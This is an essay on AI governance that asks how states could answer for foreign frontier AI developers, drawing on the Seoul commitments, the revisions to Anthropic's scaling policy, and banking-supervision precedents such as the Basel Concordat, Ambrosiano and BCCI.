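# Banking, nuclear safety and due diligence as precedents for holding states answerable for AI companies

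## What it would mean for a state to answer for an AI company

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers are based in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, but people use their models nearly everywhere. A mistake at one company can therefore hurt people whose own government has no authority over that company. States have faced similar problems with international banks, nuclear reactors, and, more generally, private conduct in one country that does damage in another. In each case they found a way, often a weak one, for the home state to answer to the others. Nothing comparable exists for AI, only a series of promises by the companies themselves, the best known of which date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

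### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the large American developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. So did Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what safeguards it needs.

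In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they will do if a model crosses one. The most demanding promise is in the fourth paragraph, where the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

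Other passages weaken that promise considerably. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and they give no outside body the job of deciding whether a company has kept them. A company should consider, "as appropriate", the views on thresholds of its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It should also share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including that government. But no home government undertook to pass anything on, and other governments learn only what the public learns unless the company chooses to tell them more.

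Governments promised less than the companies did. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which noted the company commitments and recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which appears with the declaration in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there. They also planned to work with companies and academics to identify the thresholds at which risk becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. This is the closest the Seoul documents come to a duty of the home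 state, but the ministers did not accept an obligation, and none agreed to explain to another government how their own had handled a company. China signed neither document, although a Chinese company had signed the commitments.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 twelve of them had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If IBM and Samsung are counted as missing, eight of the twenty had no framework, which is the figure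 in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories. By mid-2026 little had changed among the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed.

A company can also publish a framework without committing to much. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They gave low scores, which they thought natural in so young a field, but they also found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A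 foreign government would have to establish what a commitment required before it could complain that a company had broken it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a level for which the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

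Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures that the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is among the measures that moved from the company's own commitments to its recommendations. The safeguards already in force remained in place.

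Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept a commitment to delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.4.

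The company mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness. Some safeguards were also beyond the reach of any single company. The research organisation RAND judged its top standard for protecting models "currently not possible" and thought that developers would probably need help from the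 national security community to reach it.

Critics replied that a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep was never much of a promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting for Anthropic, conceded part of this criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding, unilateral pledge to pause and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

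The pledge had always allowed exceptions, which Williams and Freund traced through the footnotes. The first version allowed for an "extreme emergency"; the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, in which case the company would press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they preferred candour to a commitment that the company would not follow. Still, they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other developers would use it as an excuse. That fear was reasonable, since by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic, among the companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

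The collective-action argument is good, and it is a reason not to leave such promises to companies at all. Anthropic more or less agrees. In its policy, it describes third-party governance of all frontier developers as probably the best way to implement its recommendations, and urges countries to harmonise their rules.

It is hard to say whether the change breached the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the task of deciding. The promise not to develop or deploy above a threshold has no exception for careless rivals, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still lists the Seoul text. But the company published its change and its reasons, as that text allows. A foreign government that disliked the new policy had no claim on the United States, which had made it no promises.

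According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, using export-control rules and citing national security. A company's home state can stop a model when it wants to, but it has no duty to other states to use that power or to explain why it did not.

Newer pledges and laws do not close this gap, because none of them gives one state a claim against another. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, with provisions on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that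 in December several developers accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. California and New York now require safety frameworks by law, and the EU has powers over foreign developers that sell there.

### Developer D and its three states

In a hypothetical case, company D is incorporated in state A and trains its AI models there. It serves users in state B and rents servers in state C. D is a frontier developer, meaning that its models are among the most capable general-purpose models.

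State A is D's home state, the state where a company is incorporated or from which its managers run it (banking texts often say "parent" country). States B and C are host states, where a foreign company operates or people use its product. B has the users and, if something goes wrong, probably many of the victims. The machines are in C, whose police could enter the building but whose officials may know nothing about the model running inside. Only A has ready authority over D's directors, staff and training runs.

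A real company may be registered in one country and managed from another. Two states would then fit the definition of home, and any agreement would have to name one of them or require them to share the work. Under the Seoul text, the home state is the one where the company has its headquarters. In what follows, D's managers are also in state A.

Suppose D's safety framework bars it from releasing any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, unless D has tested safeguards in place. D then removes this rule from the framework and releases such a model, and someone in B uses it in an attack. What can B's government demand of A?

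### Four senses of answerability

It might say that A itself did the harm. This claim relies on attribution, the legal rule by which an act counts as a state's own. If D's release counted as an act of A, A would have to defend it as though a ministry had released the model. International law attributes a private company's conduct to a state only in narrow circumstances, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions, and an ordinary commercial release would not qualify.

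A more promising complaint is that A failed in its own duty to supervise. D's conduct remains D's, and A's fault depends on whether it had rules for such models, whether its officials checked that D followed them, and whether they acted when D dropped the safeguard. A could be blameless even though people in B died, if it had made the efforts reasonably expected of a state. It could also be at fault when D had broken no promise, because A had never asked D for one.

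B could also demand an explanation, and A would then have to tell other states how it supervises D and take their questions. B wouldn't have to wait for an attack or a finding of fault, so it could ask in the week when D rewrote its framework, while there was still time to change something. The drawback is that A might explain its supervision fully without changing anything.

Finally, B might want compensation. A state usually owes compensation because it has breached an obligation, but states can agree to pay without a breach. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault, and even when a private company built and owned the object. No such treaty covers AI models.

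People who call for states to "take responsibility" for AI companies often don't distinguish between these demands. The difference matters because a government that would never accept open-ended liability for D's mistakes might well agree to file a report every three years.

The precedents differ in what they require of a state, but none depends on attributing a company's conduct to the state. Under the Basel Concordat, a 1975 understanding among bank supervisors, the home authority has a duty to supervise a bank's business abroad as well as at home, but it does not adopt the bank's acts as its own or promise to cover its losses. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety creates a duty to explain, since each member state reports on its nuclear plants and the other members question it. Due diligence in international law is a more general legal duty to supervise, and a state that breaches it owes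 reparation for the resulting harm.

Banks and reactors are the usual comparisons because, as in D's case, a failure in one country can harm people in others. A bank's collapse can hurt depositors and bring down other banks abroad, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe. The people harmed had no say in how the home state regulated the operator, and their own governments could not send inspectors. Both industries also have decades of practice in managing severe risks, which is why Stelling and colleagues could draw on nuclear power, along with aviation, for the standards they applied to AI developers. But a bank supervisor can measure a bank's capital and a nuclear inspector knows roughly what a safe reactor looks like, whereas Anthropic, even with full access to its own models, could not say whether they had crossed its biological threshold.

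## How the Basel Concordat divides supervision between home and host countries

### Herstatt and the first Concordat

On 26 June 1974 West Germany's banking supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th largest bank, but its failure affected banks outside Germany because the supervisor acted after German banks had closed for the day, while New York banks were still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt Deutschmarks for dollars that they never received.

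Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, used Bank of England files to trace the aftermath. New York banks held back payments until the accounts concerned held enough money, and on two or three days running, clearing did not finish until one in the morning. From 1 July, the New York clearing house allowed banks to recall an international payment on the following business day. London and Dutch banks protested that this left nobody sure of having been paid. Schroders, a London merchant bank, needed half a day to raise six-month deposits that had previously taken five minutes.

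The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, responded at the end of 1974 by creating a committee of bank supervisors. It first met in February 1975 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, where central bankers already gathered, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展* (Watanabe, 2009), a Japanese history of the Committee's early years, traces the proposal to the Bank of England. More than 200 foreign banks had branches in London by then, and the Bank of England knew too little about the parent banks. It also hoped that the home central bank would help if a branch got into trouble.

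The governors also considered an early warning system for bank crises. The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* describes the result as "an informal sharing of gossip". *The Regulation of International Banking* (Hackney and Shafer, 1986) takes a more favourable view, because supervisors now had foreign colleagues they knew and could call when a bank appeared to be in trouble. Both accounts may be right, since an official with doubts about a bank will often tell a trusted colleague before putting anything in writing.

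The Basel Committee's first product was its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), soon known as the Concordat. The governors adopted it that December but did not publish it until 1981. It gave the host authority the main responsibility for supervising foreign exchange positions and liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. The main responsibility for solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets exceed its debts, went to the home authority for branches and to the host authority for subsidiaries and joint ventures.

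A dispute in 1979 showed how awkward this division could be. The US Federal Reserve, as host supervisor, proposed to collect detailed information on the foreign parents of banks operating in the United States. Petersen (1981), in *Supervising Multinational Banking Organizations*, explains that American regulators regarded a parent as a "source of strength" for its local bank and so wanted to know how strong the parent was. About sixty foreign banks commented on the proposal, which covered some information they did not routinely give even to their own supervisors. Watanabe recounts that several countries, including some Committee members, objected that the Concordat gave a host no responsibility for the parent bank. The Federal Reserve eventually accepted accounts drawn up under home-country rules and moved the most sensitive questions to a confidential form.

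### Banco Ambrosiano's Luxembourg company

Banco Ambrosiano of Milan was Italy's eleventh largest bank by assets at the end of 1981. It had about 80 subsidiaries, many of them in tax havens. One subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holding in Luxembourg, borrowed from international banks and passed the money on to group companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. Staff of the Milan bank arranged the borrowing, and lenders relied on the Milan bank's credit. In Luxembourg, the company was legally a holding company, not a bank, so the banking supervisor there did not supervise it. The Bank of Italy had no authority over a Luxembourg company and depended on what the Milan bank told it.

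Roberto Calvi, who ran Ambrosiano, was sentenced to prison in July 1981 for breaking Italy's exchange-control laws. He stayed free while he appealed, and the bank carried on much as before. When Calvi disappeared in June 1982, the Bank of Italy opened an investigation, and a few days later his body was found in London. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Italy*, a case study of the rescue, the investigation revealed $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion in questionable foreign loans. Depositors withdrew their money. In August the authorities put Ambrosiano into liquidation, and seven Italian banks financed a successor. The new bank took over the business in Italy but not the foreign items belonging to the Luxembourg company, according to SDA Bocconi (2023), a Milan business school.

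About 120 banks had claims of $600 million on that company, and they asked Italy to honour the company's debts as it had honoured the Milan bank's. The Italian authorities refused because the company was outside their jurisdiction and was not a bank. Luxembourg's supervisor also said the company was not a bank, and added that it had in reality borrowed on Ambrosiano's credit. Both answers were defensible under the 1975 text, and together they left no supervisor responsible.

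Neither state took over the debts, but the creditors eventually recovered about $400 million. Much of it came from the Vatican, whose bank had written "letters of comfort" supporting the group's loans without formally guaranteeing them. TIME's *A Moral Duty* (1984) reported that the Vatican agreed to pay $244 million in recognition of its "moral involvement".

The creditors complained that nobody had supervised the company and that nobody would pay for it. The Committee took up only the first complaint. It also avoided a quarrel over whether Italy or Luxembourg was to blame, and treated the case as one that the 1975 text had not foreseen. *Governor Ciampi and the “Ambrosiano case”* (Masera, 2020), a study based on the Bank of Italy's archives, portrays the Italian authorities as contributing to the revision as well as giving cause for it.

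### The 1983 text

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* replaced the first Concordat in May 1983. It starts from the principles that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate.

The first principle is fairly easy to check, since one can list a bank's offices and ask who supervises each. Adequacy is harder to check, and the Committee set no minimum standard for it. Several members told the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, that such standards would exceed the Committee's authority or infringe national sovereignty (*International Coordination of Bank Supervision*, 1986). Each authority therefore had to judge the other's supervision by its own standards.

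Under the Concordat, home and host authorities also have a duty to warn each other. A host authority should make sure that the home authority learns immediately of any serious problem in the foreign office. A home authority should tell the host about problems in the parent bank that are likely to affect that office. The duties differ slightly, because the home authority has to judge which of the parent's problems will matter abroad, and the word "immediately" applies only to the host.

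If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home authority should extend its own supervision to the foreign office as far as practicable. If it cannot do so, it should be prepared to discourage the bank from keeping the office. If the home authority's supervision is inadequate, the host should discourage the bank from operating in its territory or, where it has the power, forbid it. The host can also let the bank operate under special conditions. The Basel Committee's companion paper, *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (March 1983), applies the same approach when a bank first asks to enter, and advises the host always to contact the home authority before deciding.

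Supervisors told the GAO that they found these judgements difficult. A country could have good laws and a sensible organisation chart while its agency did little in practice. Calling another country's supervision inadequate was also a diplomatic matter, and some members believed they could not reject a bank for that reason under their own laws.

The Committee addressed structures like Ambrosiano's, in which a bank owns a holding company that owns other firms. It said the home authority should make sure that the holding company and everything under it are adequately supervised, or else not allow the bank to operate the holding company. If this rule had applied in 1982, the Bank of Italy could not have treated the Luxembourg company as someone else's responsibility. The text is weaker where a holding company sits at the top of a group with banks in several countries. The supervisors of those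 banks should "endeavour to coordinate", but none of them has the lead.

### Who supervises what

The Concordat divides supervision according to the legal form of a bank's foreign office. A branch is part of the bank and has no separate legal existence. A subsidiary is a separate company in the host country, and the foreign bank owns all or most of it. A joint venture has two or more parents, and usually none of them holds a majority.

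| | Solvency | Liquidity | Foreign exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch** | Mainly home, because the branch's solvency is the same thing as the whole bank's. The host still monitors its soundness in general. | Mainly host, which knows the local money market and rules. Home stays involved because the parent often controls the branch's cash. | Joint. Home checks how the parent tracks the whole group's exposure; the host monitors the exposure of offices in its territory. |
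| **Subsidiary** | Joint. The host supervises a company incorporated under its own law; home needs to know whether the subsidiary could weaken the parent. | Mainly host, because the subsidiary depends on local markets and practices. Home takes account of credit lines and other support that the parent has promised. | Joint, for the same reason as for a branch. |
| **Joint venture** | Normally the country of incorporation, for practical reasons: there is often no single parent. Responsibility can be joint if one bank dominates. | Mainly the country of incorporation, which is nearest to the business. Home authorities take account of support that the shareholder banks have promised. | Joint. The country of incorporation monitors the venture; each home authority monitors its own bank's total exposure. |

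An authority with the main responsibility for something is never the only one responsible. Even where the host has the main responsibility for a branch's liquidity, the home authority must watch the liquidity of the whole group. The biggest changes from 1975 were that the solvency of subsidiaries and foreign exchange positions became joint responsibilities, when both had mainly been the host's. The 1983 version gave the home authority more to do, but the Committee insisted that it did not reduce the host's duties.

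### Consolidated supervision

A numerical example shows why the home country has the larger role. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90. Its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, is 10. Its assets include a stake of 5 in a foreign subsidiary, which has assets of 100 and debts of 95. That stake is all of the subsidiary's capital.

A supervisor who looks only at the parent sees capital of 10 on assets of 100, or 10%. To see the group, the supervisor takes out the stake of 5 and puts in the assets that it represents:

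- group assets: 100 − 5 + 100 = 195
- group debts: 90 + 95 = 185
- group capital: 195 − 185 = 10
- capital ratio: 10 ÷ 195, or about 5.1%

The parent's own accounts were accurate, but the same 5 was counted twice, once as part of the parent's capital and again as the subsidiary's. If the subsidiary used 5 of its own assets to capitalise a third company of the same size, the group would have capital of 10 on assets of 290, about 3.4%, while the parent alone would still report 10%. A long chain of subsidiaries, such as Ambrosiano's, can therefore support a great deal of lending on very little capital.

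Under consolidated supervision, the home authority judges a bank's capital and risks on the group's worldwide business. This also lets it apply its own standards abroad. The GAO reported that regulators feared a "competition in laxity", in which banks would move business to lightly regulated centres and home supervisors would relax their rules in response. Consolidated supervision reduces the incentive to move, because the home supervisor counts a loan wherever the bank books it.

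The parent often has no legal duty to cover a subsidiary's losses. If the subsidiary in the example lost 8, the parent would have to write off its stake of 5, leaving it with capital of 5 on assets of 95. In practice, it might cover the whole loss to protect its reputation. The group would then have capital of 2 on assets of 187, about 1%. The Committee had this in mind when it wrote that parent banks "cannot be indifferent" to their foreign subsidiaries.

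It is less clear how much of a partly owned company to count. If the parent owned 60% of the subsidiary, for a stake of 3, counting all the subsidiary's assets would give capital of 10 against assets of 197, or about 5.1%. Counting only 60% of them would give 10 against 157, or about 6.4%. The Committee did not settle the question, nor did it agree on how to treat minority stakes, which could matter a good deal. Schröder, Münchmeyer, Hengst, a German bank, became insolvent after lending too much to one group of companies, much of it through a subsidiary in which it held only a minority stake. German rules did not count that subsidiary's loans as the parent's.

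Consolidated figures can also mislead in a crisis, because they add together money that may not be available in the same place. A country may block transfers abroad, or the parent may decline to rescue a subsidiary it has no legal duty to support. The Committee therefore wanted both authorities to keep examining each office separately. It also warned that bank secrecy laws could keep the home authority from seeing the accounts. Most members who spoke to the GAO no longer considered secrecy a major obstacle, but several said they had not settled how to verify the information they received.

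### What the Concordat does not oblige anyone to do

The Concordat is not a treaty and has no legal force. The Committee described its principles as "recommended guidelines of best practices" and acknowledged that member countries' laws did not necessarily contain them. The supervisors and central bankers on the Committee undertook to work towards putting the principles into practice "according to the means available to them".

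The Concordat does not require a central bank to act as lender of last resort, which means lending to a bank that can no longer borrow elsewhere. After Herstatt failed, the central bank governors announced that means of providing temporary liquidity were available and that they would use them if necessary, but they set no rules. Hackney and Shafer write that the governors assumed the home central bank would provide the money, but that the governors' statement did not make clear whether this applied to subsidiaries. In 1983 the Committee limited the Concordat to monitoring banks' conduct and soundness and excluded emergency lending.

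The Concordat also creates no state liability. If a home supervisor neglects a bank and its foreign depositors lose their money, neither the depositors nor their government can claim compensation under the Concordat. Of the four senses of answerability, it covers only the duty to supervise and part of the duty to explain, and supervisors owe these to each other only as a professional commitment.

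James Baker, a scholar of the BIS whose criticisms Watanabe discusses, thought that separating supervision from rescue solved nothing, because preventing a bank failure and containing its effects are parts of the same job. Watanabe replies that they are different tasks even within one country, since supervision concerns the health of a single bank and emergency lending concerns the stability of the whole market. He would leave who lends to be decided case by case. That fairly describes how central banks behave, but Baker has a point about incentives. An authority that must pay for a failure abroad has a strong reason to prevent it. The Concordat did not provide that incentive, though central banks would probably not have accepted it otherwise.

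### Why supervisors followed a text that did not bind them

Supervisors followed the Concordat only in part, and slowly. After Ambrosiano, Italy changed its law to require worldwide consolidated accounts and disclosure of ownership within banking groups. The European Economic Community adopted a directive in 1983 that made consolidated supervision compulsory and set a deadline of July 1985 for any changes in national law. Offshore banking centres had agreed in 1982 not to obstruct the flow of information to parent banks. A 1984 conference in Rome, attended by representatives of nearly 100 countries, endorsed the new Concordat, although an American member of the Committee thought that some of the endorsements came with reservations. Several of the Committee's own members had not finished consolidating, and only about half had a procedure for authorising their banks to open offices abroad.

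Nobody could enforce the text. Supervisors still made some progress, partly because the people who wrote it also had to apply it. The Committee decided by consensus, so no member had to apply a rule it had opposed. Supervisors could also change some of their own agencies' practices without asking parliament. Progress was slower where the obstacle was a tax rule, an accounting standard or a statute, which supervisors did not control.

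The Concordat also recommended little that supervisors did not already want. A home authority that read its banks' foreign accounts learned of losses that might otherwise surprise it, and a host authority could ask the home authority about the parent bank. George Blunden, the Committee's first chairman, had told the opening meeting that the Committee would not attempt a far-reaching unification of supervisory methods. The Concordat's principles were general enough for each country to fit them to its own system.

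Financial centres also had reputations to protect. Luxembourg had 37 banks in 1970 and 115 in 1982, nearly all foreign-owned, and after Ambrosiano's collapse international bankers doubted whether it could supervise them. It could hardly risk becoming the place where banks went to avoid supervision. Home authorities had another reason to cooperate because host countries could turn banks away, and a bank with a poor supervisor might lose access to London or New York.

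The Concordat's lack of legal force may have mattered less than one would expect. The European Economic Community had a treaty behind it, but its first attempts at sweeping harmonisation of banking law failed because member states objected. It then went one step at a time, much as the Committee did. Peter Cooke, who succeeded Blunden, argued in 1984 that the absence of legal force should not make supervisors take their commitment to the Concordat less seriously.

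The political scientist Ethan Kapstein considered the Committee little more than a gentlemen's club that had failed to strengthen supervision. The magazine *Euromoney* wrote in October 1982 that the Committee and the Concordat had failed their first test, but that most bankers believed the world would be much more dangerous without them. The Concordat's effect is hard to separate from that of the scandals, since Italy might have reformed its law after Ambrosiano anyway. But the Concordat did provide an agreed direction for reform, and it has lasted. The Committee's current principle on relations between home and host supervisors, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 13*, lists the 1983 text among its reference documents.

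### When each supervisor relies on the other

The 1975 Concordat gave one authority the main responsibility for each task. Cooke described the responsibilities in the 1983 revision as "joint and overlapping". An obvious objection to this arrangement is that each authority will leave the work to the other. A host examiner who knows that the home authority reviews the whole group may look less closely at the subsidiary, while the home authority may assume that someone in the host country is reading the loan files.

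Overlapping supervision can leave a bank less safe if each supervisor relaxes because the other is there. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor working alone misses one serious problem in five. Two supervisors who work just as hard, and independently, would both miss the same problem only one time in 25. But if each relaxes and misses half of all problems, both would miss one in four, which is worse than one supervisor working alone. In this example, a second supervisor helps only if each misses less than about 45% of problems. Two supervisors are also never fully independent, since both may rely on figures from the same parent bank.

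The Committee tried to guard against this. It wrote that consolidation did not lessen the host's responsibilities, and it told hosts to find out what supervision of foreign exchange risk the home authority carried out. It also wanted the two authorities to consult whenever it was unclear who should supervise a branch's liquidity. These precautions were sensible, but an authority that ignored them faced no penalty and could still blame the other after a failure. Baker added that the two might disagree about whether supervision was adequate, and might have opposing interests in the answer, but the Concordat offered no way to settle such disagreements.

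Still, the tidier arrangement had just failed. Italy and Luxembourg had both been able to point to the limits of their own responsibilities, and such a gap in supervision can go unnoticed until a bank fails. When two authorities are both responsible for a subsidiary, they at least have reason to ask each other about it. Joint responsibility was probably the better choice for subsidiaries, but it needed a common test of adequate supervision. The Basel Committee did not supply one until its *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), which it issued a year after another bank, BCCI, collapsed.

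## Entry conditional on adequate home supervision, and how it has worked in banking

### BCCI, a bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banking subsidiaries, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran most of the business from London. When regulators closed it on 5 July 1991, it had about a million depositors and losses of billions of dollars.

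Officials in each place had a reason to leave supervising the BCCI group to somebody else. Luxembourg's supervisor did not examine the whole group because neither the holding company nor the Luxembourg subsidiary did any banking in Luxembourg. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, which was why banks went there. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on BCCI, the bank also divided its audits between two firms, one for Luxembourg and one for the Cayman Islands. The Senate report's summary, *The BCCI Affair*, concludes that the bank's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, designed the structure to escape government control.

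BCCI's structure fell into a gap in the 1983 Concordat, which gave no supervisor the lead when a holding company sat above banks in several countries. Laifer (1992), in *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI*, argued that this exception left a void in the home country's responsibility. He also complained that the countries that endorsed the Concordat had only just begun to apply it. That complaint is too harsh, given the Italian and European legislation of the 1980s, but BCCI did operate for eight years under the Concordat, whose first principle was that no foreign bank should escape supervision.

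A host country can refuse a badly supervised bank only if it knows that the bank is the one applying. In the 1970s, a young man with little money of his own applied to buy a New York bank. John Heimann, then the state's chief bank regulator, looked into the application and found BCCI behind it. BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, so Heimann stopped the purchase. BCCI then kept buying through other people. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors take over an American banking company, later called First American, after they and their lawyers gave false assurances that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase.

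In 1988 the British, Luxembourg, Spanish and Swiss authorities tried to coordinate by forming a "college", a standing group of the authorities that supervise parts of the same bank. Hong Kong joined a year later. They wanted BCCI to adopt a structure that someone could supervise. BCCI had not done so by early 1990, when its auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and evidence of fraud.

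In April 1990 the Bank of England tried to save BCCI by agreeing that the government of Abu Dhabi, by then the majority owner, would guarantee the losses and Price Waterhouse would certify the accounts for another year. The Bank let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, beyond the reach of British and American investigators. It also withheld information that the Federal Reserve had requested about BCCI's loans against First American's shares. The Senate report estimates that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

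The Bank of England was planning to reopen BCCI as three separate banks until late June 1991, when Price Waterhouse reported that it could not tell how far the frauds went. A Manhattan prosecutor was also close to indicting the bank, and the Senate report suggests that the plan might otherwise have gone ahead. This is a guess by American legislators about a foreign central bank, though their report also criticises the Federal Reserve, which wanted BCCI out of the United States but took no position on whether it should close elsewhere. Both authorities had reasons to stay silent, since news of the losses could have started a run. A duty to warn other supervisors is weakest in that situation, even though a warning would then be most useful to them.

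### The American entry condition

Five months after BCCI closed, Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Until then, a foreign bank could open a branch with a licence from a single American state, and federal officials could not review the decision beforehand or close the branch afterwards. The Act gave the Federal Reserve Board both powers.

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Bank Participation in Domestic Markets* (2010) bars the Federal Reserve Board from approving a foreign bank's U.S. branch unless it finds that the bank is subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" by its home authorities. The bank must also supply the information the Board needs to judge the application. The Board may consider other factors, such as whether the home authorities have agreed to the new office and whether the bank will open its records on its affiliates. It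 can also close an existing state-licensed branch if the home country's supervision does not meet the standard.

This shifted the burden of proof. Under the Concordat, a host that wanted to keep a bank out had to conclude that another country's supervision was inadequate, which supervisors found diplomatically awkward. The American Act keeps the bank out until the Board makes a favourable finding, so the Board can say that it has not yet seen enough evidence, without accusing another country of poor supervision.

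The early record suggests that the condition worked mainly without formal refusals. By 29 January 1996 the Federal Reserve had received 96 applications, according to GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996). It had approved 45, was still considering 28 and had formally refused none. Applicants had withdrawn 17 of the other 23, and the Federal Reserve had returned five for lack of information and one because of weaknesses in the bank's existing American business. The reasons for withdrawal included problems with supervision, but also changes of ownership or strategy, so we cannot tell how many banks the home-supervision test kept out.

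Eighteen of the approvals were for representative offices, which market the parent bank's services but cannot take deposits or make loans. The Board could approve these even if the bank's home supervision did not meet the full standard, so not all the approvals are evidence of good home supervision.

The long wait for a decision was itself a burden on applicants. Applications for branches and other offices filed before March 1993 took an average of 574 days from filing to decision. After the Federal Reserve changed its procedures, the average fell to 293 days. Staff told the GAO that some applicants had not understood how much detail a review of their home supervision required. The number of foreign bank offices and subsidiaries in the United States, excluding representative offices, fell from 737 at the end of 1990 to 656 at the end of 1995. The Act may have contributed to that fall, but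 these figures don't isolate its effect from that of other changes affecting banks in those years.

Congress softened the condition in 1996. If the Board cannot find that a bank has comprehensive supervision at home, it may still approve the application when the home authorities are "actively working" to establish it and all other factors favour approval. In those cases the Board must consider the bank's procedures against money laundering, and it may restrict what the branch does. The exception was still in the U.S. Code in December 2025. In 2010 Congress extended the inquiry beyond the supervision of the bank to its home country's financial regulation. When a foreign bank could threaten the stability of the American financial system, the Board may now consider whether the home country has adopted suitable regulation or is making demonstrable progress towards it.

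The 1991 Act also contained a cruder protection. A foreign bank that wants small retail deposits in the United States must take them through either an American subsidiary with American deposit insurance or a branch that was already insured when the Act passed. Those depositors therefore depend much less on the bank's home state.

### The four minimum standards of 1992

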